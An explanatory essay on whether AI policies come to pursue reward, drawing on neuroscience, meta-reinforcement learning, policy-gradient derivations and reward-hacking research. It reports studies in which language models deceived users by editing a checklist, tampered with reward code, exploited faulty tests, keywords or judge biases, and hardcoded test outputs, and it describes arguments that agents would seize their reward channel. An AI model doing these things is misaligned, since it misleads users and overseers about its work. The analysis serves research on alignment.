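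All of this assumes that reinforcement explains much of what people want. The main objection is that much learning needs no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa point to classic work by Edward Tolman and others, in which animals learned associations while exploring freely and later used them to guide their behavior. Uchida, whose results support the prediction-error theory, says he doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on prediction errors, or even on dopamine.

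Byrnes can accept most of this. His agent builds its model of the world from experience, and he attributes the reward function and the learning algorithms to evolution. His argument requires only that reward shape which parts of the model a person desires. An animal that learns the layout of a maze without reward has gained knowledge but not necessarily a new desire.

Researchers have found that dopamine also helps animals learn about events that involve no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa discuss proposals that dopamine signals prediction errors about many features of the world, of which value is only one. If these proposals are right, a surge of dopamine could change what a person believes as well as what they want, and calling it the brain's reward signal would be misleading. The first premise of the disanalogy argument, that people are shaped by reward signals they do not pursue, would then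 have to refer to some other signal.

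## Reward given to the policy as an input

An engineer can easily let an AI policy observe its reward by adding one number to its inputs, whereas people have no built-in readout of their dopamine. The policy then chooses each action based on past observations, actions and rewards. Such a policy can clearly use the reward it observes, but it is less clear whether the policy pursues reward, and most experiments with these systems were not designed to test this.

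### What one look at the reward is worth

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which arm is better is set at random at the start of each episode, and the policy isn't told, so the first pull pays 0.5 on average.

Suppose the policy pulls the left arm and sees it pay. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the left arm is the good one is now:

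(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the first pull, on the left arm, gives a reward, pulling left again has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it gives no reward, switching to the right arm has the same expected reward. A policy that doesn't see the outcome of the first pull can't tell which arm is better, so its second pull has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever arm it chooses.

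Seeing a second outcome doesn't help, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it, so the third pull still has an expected reward of 0.82. After three outcomes, the majority points to the good arm 97.2% of the time, and the expected reward of the fourth pull is about 0.88.

Training can't make up for the missing reward input. The good arm changes from episode to episode, so a policy with a fixed preference for one arm earns 0.5 per pull however long it trains. If the left arm were always the good one, training could make the policy pull left, and seeing the reward would add almost nothing. Reward as an input is useful when the rewarded action differs between episodes and the policy's other inputs don't reveal which action it is.

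Even here, the policy receives only past rewards. When it chooses the second pull, its input includes the reward from the first, but the reward for the second doesn't exist yet.

### Networks that read their last reward

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) both describe policies that take reward as an input. The policies are recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. In the bandit experiments in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the network's inputs were its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. A policy gradient algorithm also used this reward to adjust the network's weights, so the reward was both an input and a training signal.

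Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new reward probabilities in each episode. They then froze the weights and tested it on new bandits. The network still improved during each episode because its internal state tracked which arms had given rewards. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than a third method that is optimal for this problem. These results are for the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have done worse. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit task, although the training algorithm still used the rewards. One of their later tests used arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the example above.

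Duan and colleagues kept the network's internal state across several episodes of the same task, so that it could use rewards from one episode in the next. They trained the network to maximize total reward over all the episodes, which can make it worthwhile to spend the first one exploring. In one of their tasks, a maze stays the same for several episodes, and the best strategy is to search for the target once and then go straight to it in later episodes.

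On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the optimal method and 49.9 for random choice. On the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 and the approximation earned 463.7. The same network could match the approximation when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices, so it could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

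These systems learn through two processes. The weights change slowly, once every several episodes, while the internal state adapts quickly in between, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later proposal by Wang and colleagues that the human prefrontal cortex works similarly. If so, part of the brain may receive something like reward as an input, even if the person can't report it.

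Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a different reward input, a desired return, meaning the total reward still to come. During training, the researchers calculate this total from the later rewards in recorded episodes, and the network learns to predict the recorded actions. Future rewards are unknown when the network is in use, so the engineer enters a target total and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The target is therefore closer to an instruction than to an observation, and the network produces the kind of actions that led to similar totals in the records.

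### Gwern's argument about inner learners

Turner limits his claim about reward to model-free policy gradient methods. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, objects that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a network that plans.

Gwern compares two networks trained by the same simple policy gradient method on a choice between two arms. The first network has no inputs. It learns to always pull the left arm, which gives reward. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left forever. Gwern agrees that reward is not the target of this network.

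The second network is recurrent and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches to the other, although its weights are frozen. For this to work, the arms must also have swapped during training, so that training favored networks that respond to a swap. Gwern describes the result as equivalent to a Bayesian model of the environment that raises its estimated probability of a swap after each failure and changes arms when doing so maximizes expected reward. In his view, a training method that does no planning has produced a learner for which reward is the target.

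One reply is that this outcome is possible but far from guaranteed. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a learner trained this way to approximate the ideal one. The network must be expressive enough, and training must find the best solution. Duan and colleagues' result with 50 arms suggests that the second condition can fail even on a simple problem. Gwern accepts that the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation, and that planning systems may also learn things that don't pursue reward.

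Another difficulty is that Turner's test for a reward optimizer requires a choice between the reward and the task, and in a bandit the task is just to get the reward. The second network uses past rewards as evidence about which arm is good, but it might do so by planning for reward or by following a rule such as "repeat the last choice if it has been rewarded, otherwise switch". Gwern points out that such a rule could replace the network's model using a tiny fraction of the compute. Planning and the rule would lead to much the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the network has reward as a goal.

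In the same discussion, a former dopamine researcher noted that people plan with models of the world, yet they sometimes sacrifice their lives for others and usually say they would refuse a machine offering perfectly rewarding simulated experiences. The researcher still thought that people pursue reward, but do it badly, and that a more capable planner would do it better.

Gwern's example also depends on the reward input. Without it, his first network can't respond to a swap until training resumes. He suggests, though without an example of it happening, that a large network in continual training might come to use its own weight changes as a kind of memory, which would let information about reward reach it without an explicit input.

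### Agents that observe reward by definition

Some theoretical work starts with agents that observe and pursue reward by definition. The best known is AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. At each step it receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and weights each program of length ℓ bits by 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No real computer could do this calculation.

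AIXI uses past rewards as evidence about which programs are correct, and it maximizes future rewards. Both uses require reward as input. But AIXI pursues reward because it is defined to, and this isn't evidence that training would give a network the same goal.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box (2011) is a device that lets an agent change its own observations, including the reward it observes. According to Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use it. He calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment with rats.

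The box changes only what the agent observes, so only an agent whose goal is the observed reward has a reason to use it. Hibbard proposes giving agents goals that refer to their model of the world instead. He says his own refusal to become a methamphetamine addict works this way, because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. This is close to Turner's explanation of why people refuse to wirehead. But the agent's model has to be accurate. Hibbard notes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

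Cohen and colleagues use their magic-box example to support the more general claim that an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never distinguish a message from what the message stands for. Suppose people send a high reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could conclude that reward depends on the state of the world or on the sending of the message. Both hypotheses fit all ordinary experience equally well. If the agent interferes and sends itself a high reward, it observes a high reward, as the second hypothesis predicts. No observation could refute that hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take over sending the message.

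This argument relies at every step on the agent receiving reward as an input. The agent forms hypotheses about where the rewards it has observed come from, and tests them against new ones. A policy that never reads a reward has no observed rewards to explain, so it would need some other reason to form a hypothesis about its grader.

### Falsifying the display

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to test what a trained policy does with a reward display. Researchers would train an agent that sees its reward from the previous step, then change the displayed reward after training and check whether the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or follows the new display. They would compare it with an agent that never sees its reward and with one that sees, before acting, what reward each available action would earn.

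In Hubinger's account, an agent that keeps earning the original reward, or that fails to earn either the original or the new one, has probably learned a goal stored in its own weights. An agent that earns the new reward but not the original has probably learned a goal that refers to the display in its environment. Hubinger considered this second case the interesting one and wanted to know when it would occur.

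A commenter in an online discussion of utility and reward, in which Hubinger took part, described a related thought experiment. In it, a person has a small light in the corner of their visual field that comes on whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants. People had no concept of genetic fitness while they were evolving, but they might have come to care about the light and only later discovered that a physical process was calculating when to switch it on. The commenter expected that an AI agent shown its reward would similarly become better at judging which actions were promising, but also more likely to tamper with whatever produces the reward.

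Another participant asked how the light could work, since whether joining a start-up increases someone's fitness depends on what they do afterwards. Many AI systems also receive a reward only at the end of an episode, so they can't be shown it during the episode. The participant later suggested joining several episodes together, so that the agent could see the rewards of earlier ones during later ones. Duan and colleagues' networks already worked this way.

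Nobody appears to have published the results of Hubinger's experiment. The most similar work is *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which studies a transformer that reads a record of its past actions and rewards. The researchers trained an attacker to falsify some of the displayed rewards so that the transformer would earn less true reward. In the bandit version, the attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's displayed payout. The researchers then trained the transformer against such attackers, and it outperformed standard bandit algorithms, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

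But Sasnauskas and colleagues trained their transformer by giving it the best action in each situation as the target to predict. This directly taught it to find the best action despite the false reward display. Hubinger's agent would instead learn from reward, with an accurate display, and would see a false one only after training.

Even if someone ran Hubinger's experiment, the result could be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers train a network on the two-armed bandit and then reverse the display, so that a payout of 1 appears as 0 and vice versa. The good arm now seems to pay only a tenth of the time. The network switches to the bad arm, and its true reward falls from about 0.9 per pull to about 0.1, which is worse than choosing without any display. A network pursuing the displayed reward would make this switch, but so would one pursuing only the true payout if it had no reason to doubt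 the display. To tell them apart, researchers would need a network that had learned the display was false.

That knowledge may be hard to get. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models the record of a game in which one of two buttons gives a reward and a scorekeeper reports each result. After the fourth round, the buttons may swap, and the scorekeeper may begin reporting the opposite of every result. If the reports flip, either change could explain it, and watching more rounds doesn't help to tell which one happened. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, without some assumption about how reports can go wrong, no strategy does better than guessing.

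Nik Khah then added one line giving the true result of one round next to the scorekeeper's report of it, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was lying. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. It answered correctly every time when the prompt stated what had happened. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and they were much older than the best models of 2026, so newer models that can reason in writing might do better.

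### Scores in a language model's prompt

A language model can take its reward as input without special architecture, because an engineer can put it in the prompt. Song and colleagues did this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had up to 50 tries at each problem, with its earlier tries in the prompt, and solved 90% of the problems at least once. When the attempts were independent and a perfect checker picked out any correct one, it solved 49%.

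The displayed scores were the model's own estimates, not the true result. Given a different prompt, the same model rated from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to 24. The scores still helped, since performance fell when the researchers removed them. A separate analysis of the model Qwen3-32B looked at attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to draw on. About 29% of the heads examined gave significantly more or less weight to a response depending on its score, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

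The paper says that the method outperforms the alternatives in all settings, but its results include exceptions. For example, one model solved 80% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition with scores in the prompt and 83% when it criticized its own answers in words. The prompts in the main experiments also included instructions to look for something new or to improve on the highest-scoring attempts. A model that raises its score may therefore be following these instructions, without having any goal of its own concerning reward.

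Showing a model its score can also lead it to cheat. The main early evidence is *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), which tested four OpenAI models of that year. A model attempted a task and saw its reward. If the reward was too low, it was prompted to reflect on how to improve, then tried again with the whole exchange so far still in its context. In one task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to make the user think it had done important research that it hadn't.

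In 10,000 independent attempts, the smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, never did this. With rewards and reflection, it did so in 2% of rollouts, each a series of attempts. For the other models, the rate rose from close to zero to as much as 97%. No model tampered with the code that calculated its reward unless it had extra training.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also collected gpt-4o-mini's high-reward attempts on a series of such tasks and trained the model to imitate them. They then gave it a single attempt at a task where it could edit its own reward function, without showing it any earlier rewards. In two of three runs, the trained model edited the function in rare cases. It never did so when the training examples came from single attempts. Showing a model its reward while generating training data may therefore affect its later behavior, even when it is no longer shown a reward.

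The researchers caution that these experiments were small and that the tasks left no honest way to get a high reward. The main comparison also changes several things at once. The models that cheated had seen a number, their failed attempts and an instruction to do better, so the number may not fully explain the cheating.

*COBALT* (2026) found that the problem persisted in newer models. It gave them feedback from incorrect test cases while they were writing programs. This feedback is a test result rather than a reward, but it puts similar pressure on the model, which has to keep a correct program even when a test wrongly rejects it. The models often exploited the faulty feedback instead. Training with such feedback reduced some of this behavior but did not eliminate it.

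## Reward used only by the training algorithm

Engineers who train language models usually keep the reward out of the prompt and use it only to adjust the policy's weights. The formula for this adjustment, the policy gradient, shows where the reward has its effect. It also helps in judging the common inference that a policy can't come to pursue a reward it never observes.

### Deriving the update

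Suppose a policy answers a prompt once and the grader scores the answer. The policy's weights give each possible answer y a probability p(y), and the grader gives it a reward r(y). The average reward is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

Training should increase J. The gradient ∇J records how fast J changes with each weight, so a small step in the direction of ∇J increases J. The grader is a separate program and its scores don't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change:

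∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. A rule from calculus gets around the problem. The gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y), so p(y) ∇log p(y) can stand in for ∇p(y):

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

Each answer is now weighted by its probability, so the sum is an average over answers sampled from the policy. The trainer can estimate it by sampling a batch of answers and averaging r(y) ∇log p(y) over the batch. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method.

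An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, with π standing for the policy:

log p(y) = Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

In the formula, everything the policy reads is to the right of the bar, and that doesn't include the reward. The reward is the multiplier r(y), which the trainer applies after the policy has written the last token. Without r(y), the formula would be the usual one for training a network to copy recorded answers, which is why the Stanford CS 224R slides describe the policy gradient as an "imitation gradient, but weighted by reward".

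For example, suppose a policy has a single weight θ and writes either A or B, with the probability of A equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5 and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. Suppose the policy writes A and the trainer takes a step of size 1. With a reward of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. With a reward of 2, θ rises to 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. With a reward of 0, neither changes. In all three cases, the policy had the same input and had already written A when the trainer applied the reward.

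### Baselines, value networks and groups

If rewards are never negative, REINFORCE reinforces everything the policy tries, though some more than others. The Stanford slides give the example of a simulated robot whose reward is its forward speed. In one batch of attempts, it falls forwards, stumbles, walks and runs. All four have positive rewards, so the update encourages falling as well as running. Subtracting the average reward solves this, because the update then discourages below-average attempts.

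Subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the gradient on average. The subtraction adds the term −b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), which equals −b Σ ∇p(y). This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Each ∇log p(y) is then multiplied by r(y) − b, the advantage, instead of r(y).

PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, replaces the constant with a prediction. A value network, or critic, takes the text so far and predicts the reward to come, and the trainer calculates how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. PPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction of the update.

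The value network learns from rewards, but its predictions go to the training algorithm and never enter the policy's prompt. But engineers often build the policy and the value network as two outputs of one network with shared weights. Training the shared weights to predict reward then changes the internal features that the policy uses to choose tokens, so the network may carry an estimate of its coming reward while it writes. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says it is plausible to think of the two outputs as a single agent in this case, though he is confused about how to reason about it. The estimate still comes from the text and past training, so it would not reflect an unusual mistake by the grader about the present answer.

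GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their mean reward serves as the baseline. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The policy writes each answer without the others in its context. Only the trainer has the whole group and its scores.

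### Four answers to one problem

For example, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used the arithmetic problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with small language models. The correct answer is 79.637. The models wrote four answers to each problem. If the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Without the tiny constant, the first advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the second is (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

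The table compares these rewards with two alternatives. In one, the grader adds 10 to every reward. In the other, it mistakenly fails the first answer.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward plus 10 | Advantage | Reward after the mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +1 | 11 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | 10 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 10 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
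| Fourth | 1 | +1 | 11 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |

Adding 10 to every reward has no effect on the update, so reward here does not work like a payment, where a larger amount is better. Multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect either, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. A variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the rewards does matter there. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update, whether all four answers were perfect or all four failed. Another variant, DAPO, discards such groups.

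The mistake in the last two columns changes all four advantages, even though only one answer's reward changed. The tokens in the answers stay the same, and the policy will behave differently afterwards only because the trainer has updated its weights.

### What the context window contains

In single-turn training, the policy reads a prompt, writes one answer and stops. A chat model might draft an apology to a landlord, which a reward model then scores. A mathematics model might attempt the problem above, and a program would then compare its final answer with 79.637.

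| | Chat model with a reward model | Mathematics model with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|
| In the context window | Any general instructions, the user's request, the draft so far | The instruction, the problem, the working so far |
| Available to the grader only | The reward model's weights, which reflect earlier human judgments | The reference answer and the checking rules |
| Computed after the last token | The score, often minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the advantage | Pass or fail, and the advantage |
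| Elsewhere in the training system | Other drafts for the same request | Other answers to the same problem |

The policy reads only what is in the first row, but that can include information about the grader. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with instructions to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a line that begins with four number signs. A reader who knows about automatic grading could guess that a program will look for that line. But the instruction is the same whether the previous answer passed or failed, and whether the program grades well or badly.

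### Rewards by coin toss

The reward arrives only after the answer is complete, so the policy's input doesn't depend on whether the grader is accurate. In random-reward training, for example, engineers replace the grader with one that assigns rewards at random. The prompts stay the same, the policy writes answers as before, and the trainer still changes the weights between batches.

The derivation above implies that with REINFORCE, rewarding answers by coin toss should produce an average update of zero. The coin toss is independent of the answer, so the average of (r − b) ∇log p(y) is the average of (r − b) times the average of ∇log p(y), and the second average is zero. Any particular batch still produces an update, because some answers get positive advantages by chance and others get negative ones. These updates move the weights randomly, with no systematic push towards correct answers.

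It was therefore a surprise when random rewards greatly improved some models. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to benchmark problems that were in the earlier training data of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On newly generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, the same model improved steadily with correct rewards and erratically with random ones. When the rewards were inverted, its performance quickly collapsed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization as the explanation, and traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

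Another explanation is PPO-style clipping, which GRPO also uses. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might therefore favor answers that the model already tends to give, which may be good ones. Researchers disagree about this too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

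Memorized answers can't fully explain the gains that Mao and colleagues found on synthetic problems. They also trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after a stage with more selective data had begun. When both trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average of 4.5 means that most runs gained far less.

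The later version in that comparison did not observe the rewards or write the answers, but the updates sometimes changed its performance greatly. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the model can already do and on the information in its prompts. In another test, they replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve the problem and show reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

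While writing an answer, a policy would have no information about whether it was being trained on correct rewards or coin tosses. The two kinds of training produce increasingly different policies over many updates, because correct rewards keep favoring the same kinds of answer while coin tosses favor answers at random.

### Turner and Ringer on what an update does

Turner's view of reward closely follows this formula. He proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" so that it doesn't sound like something pleasant. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the action, just as the thoughts that lead a person to pizza are strengthened. In a robot that puts away trash, one of these computations might be a rule for grabbing trash that appears in the center of its view, which refers to trash and not to the reward that shaped it.

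Besides the comparison with evolution, he has another reply to the argument that selecting policies for high reward must produce policies that want it. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. We therefore can't conclude from selection alone that the robot wants reward, or that it wants to reach the goal.

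The formula supports part of this. The term ∇log p(y) covers every weight that affected the answer's probability, so a positive advantage strengthens the algebra the network used to solve a problem and also any reasoning about what the checker would accept that helped it reach the answer. As Turner says, reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, but the update can strengthen such thoughts if they are already there. How often they are there depends on the network before the update, and Turner has conceded that language models may begin with them.

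In *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, Sam Ringer imagines training from the perspective of a conscious model. The model repeatedly wakes with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious, and its thinking is slightly altered each time it wakes. It never sees a reward. Ringer rejects the comparison with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits. He thinks a better comparison is asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog ever having been given a biscuit.

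Ringer uses this to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the trained agent still ran to the right. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so this result is less puzzling if training simply favored whatever behavior reached the coin than if the agent wanted the coin because coins brought reward.

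Ringer goes further when he writes that any goal a model learns will be something other than getting more reward, because the model doesn't even see the reward. The breeding comparison doesn't support this. Suppose a breeder secretly scores dogs on how well they please visitors. Dogs that care about human approval might score best, and after some generations the breeder could have dogs that strongly want approval, although no dog ever learned its score. Ringer's essay allows for such a case, since he describes a hypothetical model that pursues an internal goal highly correlated with the reward a human overseer would assign, and says that training would obviously favor it. That internal goal could be a prediction of the overseer's judgment.

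Training is also more fine-grained than the comparison with breeding suggests. A breeder accepts or rejects whole animals, whereas a policy gradient adjusts a single network, calculating separately for each weight how a change would affect the probability of the tokens in each answer. Two computations that contributed to the same successful answer can therefore receive quite different adjustments.

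### Direct access to when?

A participant in Ngo's thread asked Cotra when a model has access to its reward. The question has a definite answer in single-turn training, where the reward doesn't exist until the policy has finished writing. When the policy next runs, the old reward isn't in the prompt, but its effect on the weights is present from the first token.

The participant expected policies to learn first to want things already in view, such as a finish line. A policy would most directly come to want reward itself, the participant said, if it based its decisions on an accurate reward predictor before it learned to base them on anything else. A policy that already cared about finish lines before it learned to predict reward would have no reason to switch to pursuing reward, and some reason not to, since it would then reach fewer finish lines.

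This argument is about the order of events, which could be different for a language model that has read about reward models and test suites before its first update. Ngo said he and Cotra both expected some selection pressure towards reward-like goals. They disagreed about how much pressure it takes to teach a policy a goal only abstractly related to its training data, when more concrete goals would also improve its performance.

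### From never observed to cannot be pursued

Information about the reward can reach a policy through its weights as well as its inputs, so the fact that a policy has never observed a reward doesn't show that it can't pursue it. Egashira and colleagues show this with a checker that was accurate except that it also passed any answer containing a certain keyword, which in one version was "python". The checker's error affected the model only through the rewards, yet the model learned to write Python-like code in response to arithmetic problems. On the problem above, it wrote a program, invented its output and gave the answer −33.054. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker.

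A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. Egashira and colleagues collected 256 answers at each training step, so 100 steps could put at most 25,600 bits about the checker into the weights. The true figure must be lower because many rewards are predictable, but spelling out "python" takes fewer than 50 bits.

An update can only strengthen something the policy has already written, so the effect of a keyword depended on how often the model used it at the start, and on how much better it scored than the alternatives. When the keyword worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Purely random errors in the reward give the model no pattern to exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the errors.

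The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted or told the policy about. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a standard opening phrase. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge sometimes passed.

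None of these policies was necessarily pursuing reward. The arithmetic model may just have acquired a habit of writing Python. Its behavior doesn't show whether it was pursuing reward under Turner's definition either, because the checker also passed correct answers, so the model never had to choose between the reward and the task. One way to test for this would be to say in the prompt, without further training, that the keyword had changed to "Certainly" and that "python" now meant failure. A model with only the habit would keep writing Python, while one that was trying to pass would change its answer, even though it had never observed a reward.

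## Scores, test results and grader outputs in the environment

An agent that works over many turns may read a good deal about its reward before it finishes, while a model that answers in a single turn reads nothing about it. When the agent runs a command, the output joins the text it reads before writing the next one. That output might be a failing test, an error message, a judge's comments on a draft, a leaderboard, or a grading script that someone left in the project folder. Most of these are there because the agent needs them for its work, unlike the numerical scores that engineers deliberately put in a prompt.

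The policy gradient treats this output differently from what the model writes. The logarithm of an episode's probability is again a sum, but now it has two parts, one for the agent's commands and one for the replies it gets:

log p(episode) = Σ log π(command | text so far) + Σ log q(reply | text so far)

Here q stands for whatever produces the replies, such as the terminal. It doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the second sum has zero gradient and drops out of the update. Training changes only the probabilities of the commands, but these depend on the replies that came before. A coding agent can therefore learn to keep editing after a failure and to stop after "3 passed", without the reward ever appearing in its input.

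### Causes, copies and reports

A correlate can be a cause of the reward, meaning something the grader uses to work out the score, like the repaired program. It can also be a copy of some or all of the grader's computation, like the visible tests, or a report of the result, like a leaderboard score. Something is a cause if the agent could change the reward for the present attempt by changing that thing alone.

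| What the bug-fixing agent can read | Position | Effect on this attempt's reward if the agent changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| The program under repair | Cause | Can raise or lower it |
| An error message from running the program | Output of a copy, since the grader will run the program too | None |
| The visible test files, when the grader uses its own | Copy | None |
| The visible test files, when the grader runs these very files | Cause | Can raise or lower it |
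| A displayed score or leaderboard entry | Report | None |

An agent can run a copy before it submits its work, and so predict its reward. A report comes too late for that.

The same file can be a cause in one system and a copy in another. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) can edit files and run any command. At grading time, the test program replaces the test files, including any changes the agent made, with hidden versions and runs those. When the researchers looked for cheating, they recorded whether an attempt was present and, separately, whether it could have been effective. An agent that weakens a test the grader later overwrites has edited a copy, perhaps mistaking it for a cause, so the attempt counts as present but ineffective.

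A judge's comments can also be either a cause of its score, if the judge writes them first and bases the score on them, or only a report of it, if the judge writes them afterwards to explain the score.

Some causes of a high score are in the policy's own text, where the policy can read them as it writes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies against two reward models that were equally accurate overall and didn't check facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims and the other to displays of diligence. In 97% to 100% of test questions, policies trained against the first invented details about things that don't exist. Policies trained against the second deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in an independent measure of quality.

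### A hundred attempts at one bug

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at the bug from earlier, which has three visible tests and five hidden ones. All three visible tests pass in 60 attempts, and all five hidden tests also pass in 50 of those. Suppose also that a program passes all eight tests only if the bug is gone.

The 50 fully successful attempts achieve both "make the visible tests pass" and "fix the bug", and the 40 failures achieve neither. Only the remaining 10 achieve one without the other, so the reward can favor one goal over the other only through them. With GRPO and all 100 attempts in a single group, the advantages are:

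| Attempts | Number | Advantage if the hidden tests count | Advantage if only the visible tests count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all eight tests | 50 | +1 | +0.82 |
| Pass only the visible tests | 10 | −1 | +0.82 |
| Fail a visible test | 40 | −1 | −1.22 |

The agent read "3 passed" in all 10 attempts, whether or not the hidden tests count toward the reward. If they count, the mean reward is 0.5 and the update makes the 10 attempts less likely, along with the outright failures. If they don't, the mean is 0.6 and the update makes the 10 attempts more likely, along with the real fixes.

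The effect on the agent depends on where the 10 came from. Suppose they came from a shortcut that always passes the visible tests, such as writing the three expected outputs straight into the program, and the other 90 attempts were honest tries, of which 50 worked. If only the visible tests count, the shortcut has an average advantage of +0.82, while the honest tries average (50 × 0.82 − 40 × 1.22)/90, or about −0.09. Training then moves the agent towards the shortcut, even though honest tries earned five sixths of the reward, because the shortcut passes more reliably. If the hidden tests count, the shortcut averages −1 and the honest tries +0.11, so training moves the agent away from the shortcut.

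But the 10 might also be honest mistakes, such as programs that handle the three tested inputs but fail on a fourth. Training would then have no general shortcut to favor. The update would strengthen some wrong programs, along with whatever thinking led to them.

### What weak tests did to real training

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison, training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks. One set of runs based the reward on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both sets used the same tasks, settings and five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

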